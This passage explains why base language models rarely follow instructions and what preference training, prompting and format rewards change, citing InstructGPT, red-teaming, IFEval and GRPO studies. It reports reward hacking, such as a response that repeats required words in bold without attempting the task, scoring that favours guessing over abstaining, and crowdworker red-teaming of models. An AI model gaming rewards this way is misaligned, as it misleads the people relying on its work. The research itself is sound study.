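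The full theorem is weaker than that summary for small datasets because it subtracts a term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the term is nearly 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%, even before subtracting δ. With 100 million, the minimum is about 18%. The earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has a similar weakness. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the earlier paper's bounds guarantees nothing when the corpus is large relative to the number of statements it leaves unseen, unless one also makes an assumption about how probable those statements are.

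False statements are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But it would predict text very badly, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. A base model matches how often people give a date, so it makes one up even for people whose birthday it never saw.

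The theory suggests that formats should be easier to learn than one-off facts. In the journal version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues contrast such facts with learnable patterns such as grammar, spelling and politeness, for which they expect low error rates. Answering a question directly and closing a JSON bracket are also regular patterns with many examples on the web. If a base model misses them, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason.

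### What preference training adds

Preference training introduces what the pretraining loss lacks, a term for how good a response is. Let p be the model before this stage, q the model during training, and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x. The training maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(x, y)] − b × KL(q ‖ p)

E_q is the average over the responses that q generates. The second term is the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its supervised version, and b is the penalty's weight.

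Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which model is best by this measure. Define

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Putting both terms of J under a single average and substituting p* gives

J(q) = b log Z(x) − b × KL(q ‖ p*)

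Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q equals p*.

The optimum is the old model with its probabilities reweighted. In the invented prompt, 15% of answers were usable. If usable answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the odds of a usable answer are multiplied by exp(1/b). This raises the rate of usable answers to 32% if b is 1 and to 91% if b is 0.25. If b is one sixth, the odds are multiplied by about 400, the same as for two examples in the invented transcript. A prompt and preference training can thus have the same kind of effect, although the prompt has to be supplied each time.

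Reweighting does not correct faults that don't affect the reward, because two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio. A response that was extremely rare before training needs a very large reward to become common. For a one-in-a-billion response to become as likely as all the others together, its reward must exceed theirs by about 21 times b.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian conditioning. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and when b is 1, the optimum is exactly the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the aligned model is the posterior. This interpretation requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability exp(r) cannot exceed 1. The restriction is mild because subtracting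 a constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. Setting b below 1 amounts to counting the evidence more than once, or twice when b is 0.5.

On this reading, a developer could get the same result by generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones, without changing any weights. If 15% of responses were acceptable, that would take about seven attempts per usable answer. Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy produces only the response or responses with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

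*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematics behind this formula but notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training early, and it doubts that the exact result carries over to early stopping. Korbak and colleagues mention that in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which they cannot explain. They also take the reward model as given, although it only approximates what people want. The formula is therefore best taken as a description of what this kind of training aims at.

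A badly chosen reward will also reweight responses in the wrong direction. If a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found this all-or-nothing scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. Developers use benchmarks to choose between models and methods, although benchmarks are not themselves rewards. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if a model's two answers disagreed, the models made fewer errors but their accuracy also fell, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

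### Whether a perfect predictor would comply

A defender of pretraining might object that the web is full of excellent answers. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to predict what experts, patient teachers and careful technical writers say, so it would be capable of good answers. On this view, base models fail only because they still predict text poorly, and better pretraining will fix this.

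The first half of the objection is right, since a model needs much of an expert's knowledge to predict what the expert writes next. Kalai and colleagues likewise accept that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would not produce falsehoods. But the 15% in the worked example already assumes that the model had every proportion right. Improving a model's predictions would therefore bring its rate of usable answers closer to 15%, whether that rate started below or above it.

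Better prediction should nonetheless make prompts more effective, because a better predictor can identify the kind of document it is continuing from less text. The Codex results are consistent with this: the gap in quality between code generated after good examples and code generated after buggy ones was wider in larger models.

The objection is stronger if the training text changes. The 25% in the example depends on the collection of documents. If a large share of new web pages are transcripts of people talking to chatbots, a direct answer will follow a bare question more often, and a base model trained on those pages will answer more often without any alignment training. Developers can also change the proportions deliberately, for instance by including human preferences in pretraining. The argument from the loss therefore applies to predicting a particular body of text, and a result for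 GPT-3 may not hold for a base model from 2026.

The theory therefore predicts that a base model can produce a compliant answer but does so on only some of its runs. This prediction fits experiments in which base models already rank good answers highly, as well as some evidence from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in the internal states of aligned models that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction was present in the matching base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding what a model kept from pretraining than what it learned afterwards, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

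A model may still be unable to produce the right answer, and the theory covers some of these cases. An older type of model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "she lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" is too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must be wrong at least half the time when "she" and "he" are equally common. Prompting could not fix that, nor could it give a base model a birthday missing from its training data unless the prompt contained the date.

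In the mixture formula, these are failures of P(y | x, d) rather than P(d | x), and adding examples to the prompt can separate the two. If a base model starts to produce valid JSON after three examples, it was probably continuing the wrong kind of document before. If it still breaks the format after twenty, the kind of document is clear, so the model probably cannot write that format reliably.

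## Human ratings of base models against their trained versions

How often a base model gives a usable answer depends on the requests it receives, so measuring this requires real requests and people to judge the responses. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 and InstructGPT this way in 2022. Both models are long out of date, so the results do not describe current systems.

The researchers tested models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They compared GPT-3 given only the request, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the request), GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which had also gone through preference training. To choose the few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prompts. The team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

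OpenAI's customers had typed the test prompts into a web page that ran an early version of InstructGPT. None of these customers had prompts in the training set. Nearly half of the prompts collected this way were requests for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were questions, requests for ideas, or chat. About 40 contractors scored each response from 1 to 7, ranked the responses to the same prompt, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response attempted the right task. Their instructions for borderline cases were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

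### How much of the gap a prompt closes

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

The reward model's formula converts the first two results, preferences of 85% and 71%, into leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the few-shot prompt closed roughly half of the gap. Given the error margins, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three fifths. GPT-3 could therefore give much better answers than it did by default, and an hour's search was enough to find a prompt that produced them.

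The other half of the gap is harder to interpret. A better prompt might have closed more of it, or the training may have added something that no prompt could supply. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), leans towards the first view. It describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Its reason is that the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, but a small amount of training can still teach a model something new.

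Training on instructions was not enough to produce the gain. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which pair academic language tasks with written instructions. The contractors scored these models about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and lower than the version given supervised fine-tuning on only about 13,000 prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

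People who already use an instruction-following model tend to write instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that such prompts probably disadvantaged GPT-3. They therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. An illustrative prompt of this type is a numbered list of baby names that stops after the number 3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

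This second result counts against the simplest explanation of why base models fail, which is that they cannot tell what kind of document they are in. If that were GPT-3's only problem, its disadvantage should have been much smaller on prompts whose layout made the kind of document obvious. The contractors must have disliked something else about its responses, perhaps their inaccuracy or their failure to stop.

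### Instructions, constraints and invented facts

The contractors' answers to yes-or-no questions give some idea of what they disliked. GPT-3 failed to attempt the right task and broke explicit constraints more often than InstructGPT did. About a quarter of the prompts used to train the reward model stated such a constraint. Ouyang and colleagues had few of these ratings, so they pooled the three model sizes, which hides any effect of size. The contractors also judged InstructGPT's responses suitable for a customer assistant more often, but OpenAI reports that 81% of GPT-3's responses were judged suitable too.

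One of the clearest differences was in how often the models invented content. The contractors checked for this on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 added other information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. These tasks made up about 12% of the test prompts.

OpenAI gives slightly different figures in its announcement: 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning. On these figures, the version without preference training invented the least, even though the contractors ranked it below InstructGPT overall. This may be partly because the contractors' demonstration answers averaged only about 43 tokens, and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to make things up.

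A response that misses the requested format can also be marked down for honesty. One printed prompt contains a news article about unemployment and asks for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article and added new statistics, including a record "since 1996" that isn't in the original. A contractor would have to mark this response as both off task and invented, even though GPT-3 invented the statistics as a result of continuing the article. Some of the drop from 41% to 21% may therefore come from InstructGPT attempting the task rather than from greater factual accuracy.

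InstructGPT had similar lapses. When a prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe, GPT-3 instead wrote the recipe's next step, about baking the dish. InstructGPT also began with a baking instruction, then wrote the list, but added quantities that weren't in the recipe, such as a pound of beef. When given a news article followed by three numbered questions, GPT-3 answered in the right format. It got the first answer wrong but quoted the second correctly. InstructGPT answered the first question correctly and garbled the second answer.

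### The question about "list C"

In one of the study's best-known examples, the prompt is a question about the purpose of the list C in a short program that computes binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose some items from a larger set. GPT-3 responded with four possible answers labelled A to D, as in a multiple-choice exam, and did not choose one. InstructGPT responded that the list stores the coefficients as the program runs, an answer that Ouyang and colleagues describe as not quite correct.

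According to the caption, GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. As with the frog story, the researchers picked the prompt but not the outputs, so the printed failure was roughly as likely as a success. Someone who sampled three responses would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, though it might not be correct. This is consistent with GPT-3 being able to answer questions about code but doing so only on some runs, which a reader couldn't tell from the two printed responses alone.

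### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat popular falsehoods. By OpenAI's figures, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative 41% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-3. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 21%, so the gain came with preference training. However, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

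An instruction could change GPT-3's answers substantially without making them more useful. An automatic grader rated 28% of the largest GPT-3's answers as true when the prompt contained six sample questions and answers, and 57% when the prompt instead told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. But the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 25% to 23%, so GPT-3 avoided falsehoods mainly by saying less.

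To test toxicity, the researchers had the models continue the beginnings of sentences from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, and a program called the Perspective API scored the continuations. The models received no instruction, an instruction to be polite and respectful, or an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The researchers used the same three conditions to test social bias on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of paired sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in a detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she".

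They measured bias by entropy. If a model gives one sentence in a pair a share *p* of the probability and the other 1 − *p*, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the model gives both options equal probability and 0 when it gives all the probability to one. An entropy of 0.41, for example, corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8. In the results for the largest models below, higher numbers mean more toxicity but less measured bias.

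| Instruction | Toxicity: GPT-3 | Toxicity: InstructGPT | Winogender entropy: GPT-3 | Winogender entropy: InstructGPT | CrowS-Pairs entropy: GPT-3 | CrowS-Pairs entropy: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 | 0.783 | 0.690 | 0.353 | 0.205 |

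Without an instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. Asking for respectful text lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score but barely changed GPT-3's, while asking for offensive text raised InstructGPT's score about three times as much as GPT-3's. Contractors who rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts also found InstructGPT less toxic when told to be respectful and about equally toxic without an instruction. Training had made the model more responsive to requests for both respectful and offensive text. The toxicity scores in OpenAI's announcement, 0.233 and 0.196, match those for the respectful instruction, but OpenAI calls InstructGPT less toxic in the main text without mentioning that instruction.

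The bias scores were nearly identical without an instruction, but InstructGPT scored as more biased when instructed to be respectful. But the scores are based on entropy, which measures how strongly a model prefers one sentence, not whether that sentence is the stereotype, so a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would get the worst possible score. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a model following an instruction may simply be more certain of its outputs, whether or not they are stereotyped.

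OpenAI reports that sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse were equally rare in both models' responses to ordinary customer requests. The toxicity benchmark overstates how common such output is in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately drew as many prompts from the toxic end of the collection as from the mild end.

InstructGPT could also be worse than GPT-3 when a request was harmful. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced four more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice. The researchers had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final ratings. This is another hand-picked prompt, but here the base model did less harm because it did not answer.

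### Whose preferences the ratings measure

The win rates depend on who did the rating. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for how well they agreed with the researchers about sensitive text and about which responses were better. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about a fifth were Filipino, about a fifth were Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and about three quarters were under 35. Most comparisons received only one person's judgement, so the data don't show where people would have disagreed.

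To check that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of its own trainers, the researchers hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the trainers did. Reward models were also 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had learned from, and 70% accurate for other contractors. Both results suggest that the models did not overfit to individual raters, but they are weaker evidence about people in general because the held-out raters came from the same hiring companies.

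The raters also had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writers wanted. The writers were an unusual group, tilted towards people in OpenAI employees' networks, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

The ratings depend as much on the guidelines as on the raters. The guidelines defined a helpful response as one that answers the intended question in clear language without rambling or repeating the question. A base model that continues a document will rate lower by that standard even when its text is accurate and harmless, so the 85% figure reflects both format and values, and their contributions can't be separated.

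Raters may also respond to features that their guidelines don't mention, such as length. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that raters preferred the longer response about 59%, 61% and 67% of the time in three collections of human preference judgements, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues do not report adjusting their win rates for length. It is unclear which model a preference for longer responses would favour, since GPT-3 sometimes rambled and sometimes stopped after a line.

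### Red-teaming with the format problem removed

One way to separate values from format is to give a base model just enough of a prompt to hold a conversation, then see how easily people can make it misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, did this with models from Anthropic. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They compared four kinds of model, each with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters:

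- a plain model, which was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt
- a prompted model, which imitated 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a rejection-sampling model, which generated 16 responses from the prompted model and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful
- an RLHF model, which started from the prompted model and then learned by reinforcement to score well with the same preference model

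In the United States, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they faced. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also scored every response with the preference model and took the worst score in each conversation.

By both measures, the prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain one. The researchers had earlier found that the same kind of prompt reduced toxicity, and they suggest that fixed test sentences are less demanding than a person trying to cause trouble. The sample conversations may have made harmless replies more likely without preventing a determined user from getting harmful ones.

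Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack overall. At 52 billion parameters, the rejection-sampling and RLHF models received equally good scores from the preference model. The rejection-sampling model had no preference training itself, so some of the prompted model's 16 attempts must already have scored well. We would expect this if preference training mostly reweights responses a model can already give. Ganguli and colleagues add that these harmless responses tended to be evasive, which makes them poor examples of how a helpful assistant should respond.

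Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. The RLHF trend appears in the preference model's scores but not in the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success. Since the RLHF models had learned to maximise those scores, the improvement may partly reflect higher scoring rather than safer behaviour. The human ratings have problems too. When three reviewers judged a sample of 1,000 attempts, their agreement with one another and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, but the main results held when the researchers accounted for this.

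The plain model in this study already had a dialogue format, so its results cannot show how a base model would respond to a bare request. They do suggest that much of the problem with harmful content remains even when the format is fixed.

### Comparisons with newer models

Human comparisons of recent base models with their aligned versions are hard to find, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the InstructGPT design on everyday requests. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) includes a small comparison of poems by Llama 3.1 and by aligned models built on it, including Meta's own version and several from the Tülu project. Human judges found the base model's poems the most original in every comparison, while alignment seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original.

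The contest is too small, and poetry too unusual a task, to overturn the InstructGPT results. But the judges scored a quality that Ouyang and colleagues never asked their contractors about, and predictable, agreeable answers are at a disadvantage on it.

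## Automatic checks of format

A human rater may mark a response down for its format, facts or tone, and a single score does not show which. A program can check the format separately by counting words, searching for commas or trying to parse JSON. It gives the same result every time, but it cannot judge whether the response is good.

### How IFEval scores a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the most popular test of this kind. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints that a short program can check. The constraints come in 25 types, such as a number of paragraphs, a forbidden word, a fixed closing phrase, an answer entirely in lowercase, or output in JSON. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached up to three random constraints to a simple task, used a language model to remove illogical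 combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-made version of the test, gives the example of a request to summarise the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, contain no commas and highlight at least three section titles.

Suppose a model opens with the line "Sure, here is the summary:" and continues with 315 words that include three highlighted titles and no commas. Under strict scoring, the program checks the response as written. The length and highlighting pass, but the comma after "Sure" breaks the ban on commas. Under loose scoring, the program also checks versions with the asterisks, first line and last line removed in every combination, making eight versions including the original. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it. The version without the first line has no commas,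 so all three constraints pass.

| Score for this response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level: share of constraints met | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Prompt-level: 1 if all constraints are met, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Inspect Evals averages the four scores, which gives this response 0.67. Over the whole test, instruction-level scores are averages over all constraints, and prompt-level scores are averages over all prompts.

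Loose scoring can give a response full marks even when no single version of it meets every constraint, because the program checks each constraint separately. If the response had only 297 words after its opening line, the full version would pass only on length and the shortened version only on commas, but the response would still pass both checks. Zhou and colleagues accept that loose scoring wrongly passes some responses and treat it as a complement to the strict score.

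Neither method checks whether the text is a summary of the right page, so a base model can score well above zero on IFEval without following any instructions. For example, it might continue the prompt with 900 words of further writing assignments, with commas and no highlighting. This text would meet the length constraint by accident and score one third at the instruction level, zero at the prompt level and 0.17 on average.

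### Base models before and after fine-tuning

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) compare base and fine-tuned versions of the same models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They wanted models for financial research trained only on text from before a given date, because forecasting a market crash is not a fair test if the training data describes the crash. They trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on web text in order of date and released a copy for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They then fine-tuned copies on instructions and ran IFEval on both versions. The percentages below are averages over the copies from each period.

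| IFEval score (%) | Base, 2013–2020 | Fine-tuned, 2013–2020 | Base, 2021–2024 | Fine-tuned, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 17.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Prompt-level loose | 18.3 | 21.2 | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Instruction-level strict | 29.7 | 33.4 | 28.0 | 37.9 |
| Instruction-level loose | 31.3 | 34.6 | 29.3 | 38.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the average of the four scores by about 3 points for the earlier copies and by between 8 and 9 for the later ones. These gains are small, especially since about half of the fine-tuning examples were exercises in following instructions precisely, many of them from a collection made to resemble IFEval. After fine-tuning, the later copies still met every constraint in fewer than a quarter of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which may have limited the improvement.

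The base models' scores fell by about two points between the periods, although the later copies had trained on more text. This fits the argument that learning to predict web text better does not by itself make a model follow instructions. It is weaker evidence about whether chatbot transcripts on the web have taught newer base models to do so, because only two of the four later copies had trained on much text from after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

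The gains are larger in *OLMoE* (2024), which gives loose IFEval accuracy for four small open models at successive stages of training. Preference training here means direct preference optimization.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 20.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 19.6 | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| JetMoE | 20.0 | 30.5 | not reported |
| OLMoE | 16.6 | 43.3 | 48.1 |

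All four base models scored between 16% and 21%, and OLMo 7B did no better than the much smaller OLMo 1B. Most of these points may come from constraints that rambling text meets by accident, but confirming this would require reading the outputs. Supervised fine-tuning then added 6 to 27 points. Preference training changed the scores much less and lowered two of the three, whereas InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness came almost entirely from preference training.

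### Constraints that models have not practised

Developers now train models for tests like IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models were learning its 25 types of constraint rather than how to follow constraints in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduces IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

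Pyatkin and colleagues report both tests for Tülu 3 8B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports them for a newer family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
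| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

The table has no column for base models, which Ettinger and colleagues develop using a separate set of benchmarks. They also deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training, so a score for an Olmo 3 base model would not show how a model behaves after training on only ordinary text.

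The choice of fine-tuning data has a large effect on IFEval scores. Before settling on a mixture, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, OLMo 2, on a general set of 100,000 examples, and it scored 61.7%. Adding examples of precise instruction-following raised the score to 74.1%, while adding mathematics lowered it to 54.0%. Part of the gap between base and aligned models on IFEval therefore comes from training on this kind of task.

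Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already aligned model, further preference training built on 433 of the IFEval prompts. Its accuracy on the other 108 prompts rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but most of this improvement did not carry over to the new constraints in IFBench, where its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.0%.

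Pyatkin and colleagues attribute low IFBench scores to this kind of overfitting, but the new constraints may also just be harder. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from IFBench's training set, whose constraints differ from those in the test, it still scored only 34.9%. After preference training, Tülu 3 met 35.2% of IFBench's formatting constraints but 7.0% of those about individual words, such as restrictions on which words may appear. Even a model trained for neither test might fail these word constraints more often than IFEval's constraints.

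Longer training has raised the scores. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench. The previous version, which had less reinforcement learning, scored 47.6% on IFBench. Ettinger and colleagues measured IFBench scores of 37.3% for Qwen3 32B and 31.3% for Gemma 3 27B. These results show that an aligned model can do very well on IFEval and still miss a third or more of unfamiliar constraints. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

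### Rewarding a format in a base model

A program that can check a format can also reward a model for following it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was an early large test of this idea. The company applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between tags that marked the start and end of its thinking.

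The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. These faults survived because a passage that switched between English and Chinese earned the same reward as a clear one if its tags were in place and its answer was correct. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's test results. Later stages trained it to be helpful and harmless on general requests.

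DeepSeek's method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Pyatkin and colleagues also used. The software generates several responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward *r*. It then computes

A = (r − m) / s

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 responses out of 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for a compliant response and −0.6 for the others.

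If all 16 responses fail, they get the same reward, so training does not favour any of them. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes complies before training. When 5% of a base model's responses comply, a group of 16 contains at least one compliant response about 56% of the time, which is enough for training to make progress. Partial credit also helps. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for separate constraints, so a response that meets two out of three scores higher than one that meets none.

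The researchers applied this training to base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using a template that encouraged reasoning. Llama reached 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, and Qwen reached 87.8% and 53.7%. Tülu 3, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, reached 92.2% and 44.6%. The base models did better on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, but their training let them write up to 10,240 tokens, including reasoning, compared with 2,048 in the standard set-up. Their higher IFBench scores may come from the reasoning rather than from starting from a base model.

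Pyatkin and colleagues do not give scores for the base models before this training because, they say, a model without a chat template cannot be tested. But Kelly and colleagues ran IFEval on base models, and so did *OLMoE*. Scoring the base models on plain-text prompts would have shown how much of the 88% came from the training.

High compliance did not make these models useful. The Qwen model that passed 87.8% of IFEval scored 1.1% on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the overall quality of responses. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its weak results on other tests to the lack of any general alignment training. They also give an extreme example of a response optimized only for the reward. The prompt was a pricing problem about a flower shop, with instructions to write at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections and include words such as "shoulder" and "interview".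 The response repeated the required words in bold over and over and did not attempt the problem.

To discourage such responses, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model for general quality. A response that met its constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. This raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 21.3% to 31.6%, close to the 33.5% it had before the format training. But its IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, losing most of the earlier improvement from 25.5%. The two rewards conflicted in this experiment, as they often must when a constraint is as arbitrary as a ban on repeating any word in a recipe.

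### Correct answers that a program cannot read

Format also affects tests meant to measure something else. A program that grades mathematics has to find the answer in the model's text before checking it. A base model might correctly answer 102, then invent a new problem whose answer is 8. If the program takes the last number in the text, it reads 8 and marks the response wrong.

Unreadable answers can greatly lower a score. If a model solves 60% of the problems, but the program can read only half of its correct answers, the measured score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Fine-tuning that taught the model to state its answer clearly and stop would double the score without improving its mathematics.

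Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) guarded against this when comparing models before and after fine-tuning in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They used a specialised program to extract mathematical answers, citing evidence that differences in output format can change scores significantly, especially for base models. Their coding comparison includes only the larger models because the smaller base models' results were too noisy.

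A result in *OLMoE* shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, rose from 3.0% to 40.5%. The prompts contained eight worked examples, which should have shown the base model how to present its answers, so a format problem seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But someone would have to read the base model's responses to find out how many correct answers the program had missed.

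A chat template can also lower a base model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math base models solved more problems when given the bare question than when given the same question in a chat template. They suspected that the models had been pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a prompt with a template less familiar.

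When researchers test a base model in an unsuitable template, they record a low starting score and may credit reinforcement learning with adding an ability when it only recovered one the model already had. Ettinger and colleagues cite a case from Liu and colleagues in which correcting the prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did. Researchers can guard against this problem by testing the base model with several prompts and using its best result as the starting point.

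### Prompts, training and constrained decoding

A developer who needs a fixed format can write a prompt that makes the format the likely continuation, as the JSON pattern did for base models that had to name a decision. The developer can also train the model to follow the format by default, without such cues. Both methods make a compliant response more likely, but neither guarantees one.

Constrained decoding can guarantee some formats without changing the model's weights. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

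q′(t) = q(t) / Σ q(u)

Here *q*(*t*) is the model's original probability for an allowed token *t*, and the sum runs over all allowed tokens *u*. If the output must be a JSON object, the only allowed first token might be a curly bracket. A base model that gave the bracket a probability of 2% must now produce it. The program permits the stop token only when every bracket is closed, so any output that finishes is valid JSON. A response that reaches a length limit first can still be incomplete.

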